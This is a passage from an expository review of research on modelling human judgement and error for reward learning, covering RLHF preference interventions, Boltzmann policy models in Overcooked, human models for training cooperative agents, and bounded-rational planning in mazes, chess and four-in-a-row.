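Researchers usually respond to a poor fit by changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people judge, without changing the rewards. They tested three kinds of intervention in the same delivery task.

In the display experiment, participants saw either each clip's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. Displays like this wouldn't work in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, which is still unknown when the preferences are collected.

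In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised using it to judge 12 pairs of clips, with feedback on each pair. They were then asked directly, on screen, which path had the higher value of that quantity. In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery task and were then tested on a new task with a spaceship and different rewards.

In the wording experiment, only the question differed between the groups. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judgement by partial return. A third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgement by regret.

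The table shows the percentage of judgements that agreed with the target model when the model makes no errors.

| Intervention | Target model | People (changed / control) | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
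| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displays and training moved people towards both models. Training in partial return also carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second task. People trained in regret did report more difficulty focusing, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the control group already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

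Changing the question had a moderate effect for partial return and no clear effect for regret. The study's summary lists the regret wording as slightly improving agreement, but agreement fell by about one percentage point. Only the cross-entropy improved, by a small and non-significant amount.

The wording of the question had even less predictable effects when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. With random outcomes, judging a path by the quality of the decision (regret) can give a different result from judging it by how much the van's prospects actually improved (a third standard). The experiment tested two questions, each shown to ten people, and neither significantly increased agreement with the standard it was meant to encourage. The question meant to encourage the third standard, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead made judgements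 fit the regret model significantly better.

These numbers are less certain than one would expect from hundreds of judgements. In the training and wording experiments, the statistical tests counted each judgement as a separate data point, although each group had only nine or ten people. One unusual person could account for a tenth of a group's data. Screening may also have affected the groups differently. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the display experiment, different groups saw different pairs of clips, so part of the effect could come from the clips.

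In all four experiments without tunnels, regret matched more of the control groups' judgements than partial return did. In the training and wording experiments, these groups had seen the running score while practising, but not the regret. If practice had biased them towards either model, it should have been partial return, yet regret still matched more of their judgements. These results support the original finding by Knox and colleagues with new participants.

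### Whether this validates the model

The control groups test how well a model predicts people's normal judgements, and the partial return model predicted those judgements badly. A model's fit to people who have been trained to follow it does not test this. When participants are asked "which path has the highest score so far?", their agreement with partial return mostly shows that they can follow an instruction.

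Still, the interventions can be useful for learning rewards, because a program needs a model that describes the judgements it receives, even if people would have judged differently without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could check whether the changed judgements led to better learned rewards. In the display and wording experiments without tunnels, they generally did. In the first training experiment, regret training helped, but the rewards learned after partial return training were often poor. Adding 50 artificial comparisons, each between a clip that reached the destination and one that did not, improved those rewards. This suggests that the difficulty was again in telling whether each move lost or gained reward.

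On the new task, training people in regret led to better learned rewards, although it had not made their judgements fit the regret model any better. Closer agreement with the model therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Chance may have contributed, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the learned rewards by inspecting curves instead of running a statistical test.

It is harder to tell whether training leaves people's own wishes intact. Participants in these experiments learned the rewards from the researchers, so they had no personal wishes to distort. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, people trained in partial return answered 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. The partial return group was often giving answers it did not fully endorse. If this happened when people judged behaviour they cared about, a program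 could fit their answers very well and still learn something they did not want.

A model that fits people's judgements after they have been trained is only valid under the conditions of that training. It would be a mistake to apply the fitted model and β to judgements from untrained people, or from people who saw a different question.

### What counts as a rational preference

Regret rests on its own assumption that perfect driving follows every clip, because *V*\* is the reward that a perfect driver could still collect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that perfect driving can be the wrong standard when the system learning from the judgements will never be perfect. In their example, one car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and another takes a longer, safer road. The short road is better for a perfect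 driver. But if people prefer it and the car trained on their judgements steers imprecisely, that car may go over the edge.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the perfect driver in the formula with the driver the person imagines. According to their theory, the ideal judgements are those that produce the best system after training, given the available clips and the system's limits. Whether a preference is rational then depends on facts about the system that the person judging may not know.

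In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, the trained system acted at random a fixed share of the time. It usually did better, but not always, when the simulated judge knew about this noise. When the share was 50%, the system averaged −7.36 if the judge knew about the noise and −8.45 if the judge assumed perfect control. When the share was 10%, assuming perfect control gave the better result, 3.11 against 1.47.

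Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's judgements by asking 259 participants, recruited through Prolific, to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each.

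People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the chance that the one who saw the crashes has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in, so it may not describe less certain judgements.

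Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about what the car can do. Written comments partly support this, because people who had seen the crashes described the car's abilities less favourably. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, which would change the reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a program that ignored the earlier videos would infer different rewards from two groups that had judged the same kinds of driving.

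### Comparisons of language-model answers

People training a language model usually compare two single answers to the same question, so each "clip" has only one step and the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the usual training method follows from either model, although the partial return model requires assuming that nothing after the answer matters. The difference could reappear if people compared whole conversations, where an early answer can make later ones better or worse.

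The Bradley–Terry model also gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles can arise even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair, which is no better than guessing. A separate model for each rater could predict every choice.

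Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and others (2025), who found that people rating language-model answers have a lot of freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often differ. They also cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A Bradley–Terry model with one reward function for everyone treats the disagreement between raters as random error, and would count the deliberate teaching as evidence of what people prefer.

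Counting a tie as half a choice for each answer can also hide disagreement between raters. If every rater finds two answers equally good, the totals are the same as when half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, so the Bradley–Terry model learns equal rewards in both cases.

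## Cooperation in the video game Overcooked

Playing a video game takes hundreds of small decisions, so it reveals more of a player's habits than a single comparison of two clips. In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver soup together. Researchers use a simplified version to test whether models of human error can predict what a player will do next.

### The game and the recordings

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of Overcooked. Each of the two players controls a chef in a small kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving area. Each soup they deliver earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever the chef is facing, or stay still.

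Three of the kitchens matter most here. In Cramped Room, the chefs share a tiny space and easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, they can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone, so they have to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk playing together. After removing incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had 16 games in Cramped Room, 16 in Coordination Ring and 12 in Forced Coordination. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. The recordings for each kitchen therefore contain tens of thousands of actions, but from at most 32 people.

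To stay in the data, a pair had to deliver about 11 soups in Cramped Room or 8 in either of the other kitchens. Excluding the weaker pairs leaves players who are closer to the best possible play, which should favour models that assume people are nearly optimal.

In most experiments with gambles, matrix games and routes, a poor prediction could mean that the model used the wrong reward. In Overcooked, every soup is worth the same to both players, and the aim is to deliver as many as possible within the time limit. If a model with this reward predicts badly, the most likely cause is the way it represents players' mistakes.

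This reasoning assumes that players accept the aim of the game. When Carroll and colleagues later had people play with computer partners, many did not try to cook and got in their partner's way, apparently to see what would make it fail. Such behaviour is unlikely in the recordings of human pairs because low scores were excluded.

### How a model can learn a habit

Boltzmann rationality over trajectories learns nothing from the four days on which Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter took the worse route, A. Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential to policies instead of trajectories:

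$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

Here *J*(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Since the person keeps the same policy, each action is evidence about which policy it is. To predict the next action, the model averages over all policies, weighted by how probable each one is given the person's past actions:

$$P(a_t \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{\pi} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(\pi \mid \text{past})$$

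With a continuous range of policies, the sum becomes an integral.

Suppose there are only two routes, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and β = 1. The trajectory model gives A a 27% chance every morning. For the policy model, suppose only two habits are possible. Someone with habit A takes route A on 90% of days, and someone with habit B takes route B on 90% of days. Over five days, habit A earns 0.5 on average and habit B earns 4.5. The difference is 4, so the initial odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of habit B. Each day on route A is nine times as likely under habit A as under habit B, so it multiplies the odds of habit A by nine.

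| Days on route A so far | Odds of habit A | Chance of A the next day, policy model | Chance of A the next day, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 55 | 11% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 21% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 58% | 27% |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 4 | 120 to 1 | 89% | 27% |

The policy model initially gives route B a higher probability than the trajectory model does, but two days are enough to change its prediction. Its prediction would change more slowly if the habit lost more reward. Counting the reward over ten days instead of five raises the initial odds against habit A to about 3,000 to 1, and after four days on A the model gives only a 65% chance of A on the fifth.

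It would also learn more slowly if habits were weaker. If each habit meant taking the usual route on only 60% of days, a day on route A would multiply the odds by 1.5. In the full model, a parameter called α sets how consistent people are before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which means most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state. Raising α to 1, which allows for more random behavior, made predictions of human play worse.

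### Predicting the next action

A kitchen has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network takes in the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers, and each set of random numbers gives a different policy. They trained it to produce policies that deliver soup and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, had each one play a game, and trained a second network on these games to predict the next action from the play so far. This requires the game's rules and reward, but no recordings of people playing.

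The first test of the method used simulated people who walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Some always went round the same way, and others chose a side at random each time. The policy model predicted even the random ones better than Boltzmann rationality did, because it learned that they never turned back once they had set off. Boltzmann rationality still gave some probability to a change of direction.

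For the main test, Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings of human pairs in the three kitchens. Each model predicted a player's next action from the game up to that moment. Guessing at random among the six actions gives a cross-entropy of 1.79. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor an optimal policy trained by self-play (playing with copies of itself) did better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted almost as well as behaviour cloning.

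For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a state that one player reached several times in a game, taking the same inferior action each time. Boltzmann rationality predicted the wrong action every time, while the policy model adapted to the player.

The behaviour-cloned model could have been stronger. It learned from about half the recordings, or six to eight games per kitchen, and it predicted from the current state alone, whereas the policy model could also use the player's earlier actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) found that behaviour cloning predicted people better in Minecraft when it had access to the game's history. A cloned model that used the game's history might therefore have a clearer lead in Overcooked.

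### Staying still

More than half of the recorded actions in Overcooked are "stay", so a model can score well without capturing how people cook. If 60% of actions were "stay" and the other five actions were equally common, a model that always predicted these percentages would have a cross-entropy of 1.32, far below the 1.79 of random guessing.

Much of this standing still may come from how slowly people press keys, not from poor decisions. The game runs at between six and seven steps per second, so someone who presses three keys per second stays still for more than half of the steps. Carroll and colleagues also noticed that real players moved much more slowly than an optimal planner predicted. Boltzmann rationality gives no reason to expect this, because standing still usually delays the next soup.

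Laidlaw and Dragan tested how much the "stay" action mattered by removing "stay" steps from the recordings and the "stay" option from the models' predictions. Boltzmann rationality then predicted better, but still not as well as the policy model and behaviour cloning. Those two had similar cross-entropy, though the policy model predicted the correct action slightly less often.

They also tested a version of the policy model that had no information about the reward. It started from random policies and assumed only that people are consistent. This version seemed to rival both behaviour cloning and the full policy model when "stay" was included, but it predicted poorly when "stay" was removed. The scores on all actions are therefore weak evidence that the policy model captures what players are trying to achieve. The scores without "stay" are much better evidence, because information about the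 reward clearly improved those predictions.

### The choice of β

Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both Boltzmann models. This was the lowest value they found at which the simulated players still earned a reasonable number of points, and below it the score fell almost to zero. They didn't fit β to the recordings.

Too high a β can make a model's predictions worse than guessing, so a lower β might have improved Boltzmann rationality's predictions. But players who behaved as that model predicts would hardly ever deliver a soup, and the recorded pairs delivered at least eight. Independent errors at every step soon ruin a plan, while a person who takes the same slightly longer path all game can still cook well. A single β for independent errors therefore can't easily account for both people's actions and their scores.

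Another possible remedy is to let β vary with the state of the game, much as Zhu and colleagues let it vary between matrix games. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, worked out the mathematics and planned to compare this model with both Boltzmann models on Overcooked recordings from 88 people, but did not do so. Varying β could account for people being less reliable in crowded or unfamiliar situations. It would not explain the commuter's behavior, because any positive β makes the better route more likely than the worse one.

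### Whether better predictions make better partners

One reason to predict people is to train a computer partner that works well with them. The partner plays many practice games with a model of a human player and learns what earns the most points with it. Laidlaw and Dragan trained partners this way, using Boltzmann rationality, the Boltzmann policy distribution and behaviour cloning as the human models. They tested each partner with a "human proxy", a simulated player cloned from recordings that the behaviour cloning model had not been trained on.

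Partners trained with the policy model scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. Their scores came close to those of partners trained with behaviour cloning, though not in every kitchen. Giving a partner memory so that it could adapt to the player's habits made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train.

A human proxy is a poor substitute for a person. It is trained on the same kind of recordings and by the same method as the behaviour-cloned model, so partners trained with that model probably have an advantage when tested with the proxy. In Forced Coordination, most of Carroll and colleagues' cloned players also scored well below an average person when paired with themselves. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that cloned players in three kitchens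 did not cover the full range of ways people divided the work, measured by each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in pots.

Unlike people, proxies also never learn during a game. In Cramped Room, a partner trained by self-play always delivered soup along the same path, even when someone was standing in the way. Carroll and colleagues saw people notice this and keep the path clear. Such adaptation helps a badly trained partner, so tests with proxies can exaggerate the benefit of a good human model.

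Carroll and colleagues' own test with 60 people fits this explanation. Each person played in five kitchens with one of three kinds of partner. In three kitchens, partners trained with a behaviour-cloned model of a human scored higher than both kinds trained only with other programs. In the other two, they scored about as well as the better of those two kinds. The advantage was smaller than with proxies. It was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed games with inactive or uncooperative people, but when uncooperative people were included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

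The cloned human model predicted these live players much less accurately than it had predicted the proxy, but it still helped train a better partner. The same kind of model hurt performance when Carroll and colleagues gave it to a planner that worked out its moves in advance. The planner often got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy and earned few or no points. It did well when its human model was an exact copy of the proxy. How accurate a human model must be therefore depends on how the partner uses it.

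### Accurate predictions and unfinished houses

Laidlaw and colleagues used Minecraft to test how well human models predict single actions and, separately, how well they reproduce a whole performance. In their game, a person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models. The table shows each model's cross-entropy when predicting the actions of people building alone, and how much of the house the model completed by itself in ten minutes.

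| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. The approximate Boltzmann model did worse than a uniform guess over all of them, which would score about 9.9. It also built too quickly, completing 79% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. As in Overcooked, a model based only on reward predicted human speed poorly.

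Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best but finished much less of the house than people did. Small errors took it into situations the recordings didn't cover, where it made more errors. The piKL model starts from the cloned policy and searches ahead for actions that earn reward. It was slightly worse at predicting the next action, but it built at a human pace.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, although behaviour cloning had the lowest cross-entropy. They then tested one piKL-trained assistant with real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions than when building alone. People rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The study did not include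 tests with real people for assistants trained with the other human models, so the ranking of the models is based on simulations.

### Human models for driving and handing over objects

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, examined the link between realism and usefulness directly. They used recordings of German traffic to build eight models of motorway drivers, and recordings of human pairs to build six models of people handing over an object. None was a Boltzmann model. Some used hand-written rules, others learned from the data, and two of the driving models accelerated at random.

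Jiang and colleagues used several standard measures to score how closely each model's movements resembled those of real people. They then trained robots with each model and tested every robot with versions of all the models fitted to separate recordings. If a measure of realism is useful, training with the model it rates highest should produce one of the best robots. They gave each measure a score from 0, if the model it rated highest produced the best robot, to 1, if that model produced the worst.

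No measure did well throughout. One compared hand-chosen features of movement, such as speed and acceleration, and its average score over these features was 0.00 for driving and 1.00 for handovers. The handover model that looked most human by this measure therefore trained the worst robot. The Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of movements, also scored 1.00 for handovers in every version. Another measure, density, did well for handovers, but its driving score changed from 0.85 to 0.01 when the researchers summarised each movement in four numbers instead of three.

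The driving model that trained the best or nearly the best robot crashed in 63% of its own simulated runs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers teach a robot to cope with danger, as long as the drivers' behaviour has some structure. The two random drivers crashed even more often, but robots trained with them did poorly.

The choice of test partners may explain part of this result. Each robot's overall score was its average over all eight driving models, five of which crashed in more than 40% of runs, so a robot that had practised with dangerous drivers had an advantage. But even when the test used only a realistic rule-based driver, the robot trained with that driver did worse than robots trained with five of the other models.

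The study used only two tasks, which gave two largely separate tests of whether each measure could identify a good model, and all the test partners were simulated. It also measured how human a whole movement looked, which is different from predicting the next action. The results are good evidence against choosing a training partner by realism alone, but they do not show that accurate prediction is useless.

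### Partners trained without human recordings

A human model may not be necessary if practising with varied or difficult partners matters more than practising with accurate ones. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation for their results, since a cloned player behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so leads to a wider range of situations. They thought it unlikely, because programs trained with a small population of other programs still did badly with people. Their population had only three members, so a more varied one might have worked.

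In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary the behaviour of practice partners by penalising them for entering chosen game states. A partner that has to avoid one spot in the kitchen finds another way to cook that is sensible but suboptimal. This resembles the systematic suboptimality in the Boltzmann policy distribution, but the researchers impose it without trying to predict how common each habit is.

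In a simple game where four players must reach four different destinations, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with partners from separate training runs. Kang and colleagues' method scored 982 and 957 in the same two tests. They also tested it with real people in Overcooked and report that it worked well.

Modelling the partner does not always help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests agents that estimate their partner's strategy and adapt to it. In the Forced Coordination layout, an agent trained simply to play well with a population of partners did better than two agents built around a model of partner behaviour. The study's explanation is that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, can be a disadvantage when the kitchen requires each player to keep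 to a precise role.

Recent studies also differ in what they count as a good partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports scores with human proxies, and separately measures how well an agent predicts its partner's next move. In *CooT* (2025), each person plays with seven agents in every kitchen and then ranks them by performance. Because the same people play with every agent, the comparison isn't affected by differences in skill between groups, as it could be in Carroll and colleagues' design. But people improve as they play, so the order of the agents can affect both the scores and the rankings.

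These live studies compare ways of training a partner, but none compares Boltzmann rationality with the Boltzmann policy distribution. The evidence that the policy distribution produces better partners therefore still comes from games with a cloned player. The evidence that it predicts play better is stronger, because it comes from recordings of real people. Better prediction also matters for inferring rewards, since a model that can't explain play when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the right reward when it is hidden.

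## Planning with limited search and attention

The Boltzmann policy distribution can learn that an Overcooked player keeps taking a slow path, but it doesn't explain why the player settled on it. People may look only a few moves ahead, or notice only part of the scene, and then choose sensibly given what they have found. Their mistakes would then depend on the structure of the problem, and even a careful person would repeat a mistake whenever the important fact lay beyond where she stopped looking.

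Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that under Boltzmann rationality the probability of an action depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. They illustrate this with two mazes, each containing a blue star and an orange star. In the first, the way to the orange star is easy to find, and the agent goes there. In the second, the best path to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. A Boltzmann model has to predict the same choice in both mazes.

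### A trap two moves away

Suppose a player must go left or right. Going left earns 5 points on the first move and loses 8 on the second. Going right earns 1 point on each move. The totals are −3 and 2, so right is better by 5 points. At β = 0.5, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 8% of players will go left.

A player who is just as noisy but looks only one move ahead compares 5 with 1 and goes left 88% of the time, which no positive β can produce.

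The table shows what happens if the trap comes one move later (left gives 5, 0 and −8 points, and right gives 1, 1 and 0), or if the original trap takes away 16 points instead of 8.

| Share who go left | Original problem | Trap one move later | Trap costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, counts every move | 8% | 8% | under 1% |
| Looks one move ahead | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Looks two moves ahead | 8% | 82% | under 1% |

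Delaying the trap doesn't change the Boltzmann prediction, but players who look only two moves ahead then fall into it. Raising the penalty doesn't help players avoid a trap they never see.

The models are harder to tell apart in a mixed group. If half the players look one move ahead and half look two, 48% go left in the original problem, which is also what a Boltzmann model with β = 0.017 predicts. When the trap subtracts 16 points, both models predict 44%, so this test can't separate them. When the trap comes one move later, the mixed group goes left 85% of the time, while the Boltzmann model still predicts 48%.

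In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every "gem" without passing through the same point twice. Always moving to the closest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, where players had to plan two to eight gems ahead.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with the opposite structure, in which the best sequence of choices began with a large loss and led to later gains. People considered several branches of the decision tree but dropped unpromising ones early, a shortcut called pruning. A person who prunes a branch because of its first loss never finds out what comes after it. In another task covered by the review, people traced a rewarding path through a moving field of disks. Under pressure, they preferred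 to look less far ahead or update their plan less often rather than make their calculations less precise.

### Inferring how long someone searched

Jacob and colleagues built a model that estimates how much computation a person spent before acting. They call this amount the inference budget, written *b* here. Each time a person acts, the model draws a budget, runs a search procedure for that long, and turns the result into action probabilities. Since nobody can observe the budget, the model averages over all possible values:

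$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

Here π gives the action probabilities after a search of length *b* with reward function *R*, and *p*ᵢ(*b*) is how often person or group *i* uses that budget. The program fits the rewards and budget frequencies that make the recorded actions most likely. In the trap example, with known rewards and β = 0.5, if 48% of a group go left, the group must be about half one-move and half two-move players.

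Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which build each step on the previous one and can give an answer whenever they stop. A search of length 20 produces the answers for lengths 1 to 19 along the way, so trying all twenty budgets takes no longer than trying the largest, whereas running a separate search for each would be slow.

The first test of the method used routes through mazes with five exits, produced by five simulated agents rather than people. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The program recovered these search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The β values fitted to the five agents did not differ significantly, even though the agents searched very different distances ahead.

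The Boltzmann model was a weak baseline, however. Random guessing among the four directions would get about 25% of moves right. According to the formula in the paper, the Boltzmann model valued a move by the best exit it could lead to, however far away, so in a maze where agents can turn back it would rate almost all moves the same. The budget model also had an advantage because it had generated the data. The maze test therefore shows that the program can find budgets when they exist, but it is no evidence that people have them.

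### Describing colours and playing chess

Jacob and colleagues studied human communication using 948 recorded games, with 46,994 rounds in total, in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to click on it. If the target is a bluish purple and another patch is also purple, a speaker who thinks only about the target calls it "purple", but one who imagines how the listener will interpret that word may say "blue" instead. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning, much like the levels in level-k models of matrix games.

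The budget model and the Boltzmann model were about equally accurate. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's target in 84.0% of rounds and the Boltzmann model in 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the Boltzmann model scored 83.5% and the budget model 82.7%. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%. The test set had about 4,700 rounds, so chance could produce differences this small.

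Judging by the inferred budgets, the least successful pairs seemed to use only literal descriptions, while better pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. But Jacob and colleagues measured skill by how often a pair won, apparently in the same games they used to infer the budgets, so the two measures are not independent.

The chess test used games from the website Lichess. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to estimate how likely people are to play each move and how good each position is. These estimates represent a player's first impressions. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, one position at a time. The budget is the number of positions it examines. As the budget grows, the choice of move depends more on what the search has found and less on the first impressions.

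The comparison model in this test used the same kind of search, but inferred how strongly players stick to their first impressions instead of how long they search. Earlier research had found this approach the most successful for modelling individual players. It is not a Boltzmann model. The table shows the percentage of 12,040 test moves that each model predicted correctly.

| Players grouped by | Reliance on first impressions inferred | Length of search inferred |
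|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The network without search predicted 42.06% of moves, and searching 100 positions for every player raised that to 43.64%. Inferring how long players of different ratings search added half a percentage point over the fixed search and beat the rival model by 0.4 points, or about 48 moves. Each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The comparison between the two models is somewhat more precise because they were tested on the same moves, but the advantage is still too small to be convincing. The test moves were a random sample from the same month's games as the moves used to fit the budgets, so the test covered new moves but not a new group of players.

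Inferred budgets rose with a player's Elo rating (a measure of strength calculated from results), the opponent's rating, and the time allowed for the game. We would expect all three trends if the budget measures thinking. But the model used the same neural network for every player, so if strong players have better first impressions, it can represent this only as a longer search.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much chess expertise depends on search. In their review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players had little time or had to count backwards while playing. Both conditions were meant to disrupt search but leave pattern recognition intact, and both hurt experts more than novices. Other studies found no difference in search between the two groups. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that no theory yet describes step by step how people plan in chess.

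### What players learn in a simpler game

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game that is easier to model. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is still far too big to search completely, with about 12 million billion positions.

In their model, a player first judges a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, and giving each a weight. The player then searches ahead, always continuing from the line of play that looks best so far. Suppose black has two possible moves, which look worth 2.3 and 1.8. Black explores the first and finds a reply by white that reduces its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so black explores that next. If the search had stopped before finding white's reply, black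 would have chosen the first move.

The model also simulates lapses of attention by randomly ignoring some patterns before each move, so it may miss an obvious threat. It drops lines of play that look bad and adds random noise to its evaluations.

Forty people played against each other, making about 137 moves each. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to part of each person's moves and tested it on the rest. It predicted 40.8% of moves exactly, far more than choosing an empty square at random would. Of 22 alternative models, the ones that predicted poorly lacked the pattern counts, the search or the lapses of attention. This suggests that limited search and limited attention each explain some of the players' errors that the other can't.

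Another 40 people played against a computer and then did two new tasks with the same game. The model, fitted to their play, predicted 58.6% of their choices between two given moves, where guessing would get 50%. Its predictions correlated at 0.38 with their ratings of positions. These numbers look low partly because the researchers chose difficult positions. The model did better than an "oracle" that always picks an objectively correct move. A Boltzmann model that used the true value of each position would favour the same moves as the oracle at any positive β.

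*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate how much better than 40.8% a model could do. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, comparing the search model with such networks led researchers to add a bias in opening moves and change how the model plays endgames.

To study skill, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play five sessions. The players' ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer lapses of attention account for 46. The players' weights for the patterns got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. About 15 points of the gain are unexplained. The estimated planning depth rose by about one move between the first session and the last.

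A Boltzmann model could describe this improvement only as a higher β. It would not distinguish a novice who overlooks a threat on the board from one who sees it but fails to anticipate the reply, even though the two make mistakes in different positions. Because players improve, a model fitted to someone's first session would also underestimate how well that person plays in the fifth.

The main results also held for 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Over those games, they planned further ahead and overlooked less. Unlike the laboratory players, they also got better at judging patterns, perhaps because their judgements were worse to begin with.

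### Failing to notice part of the scene

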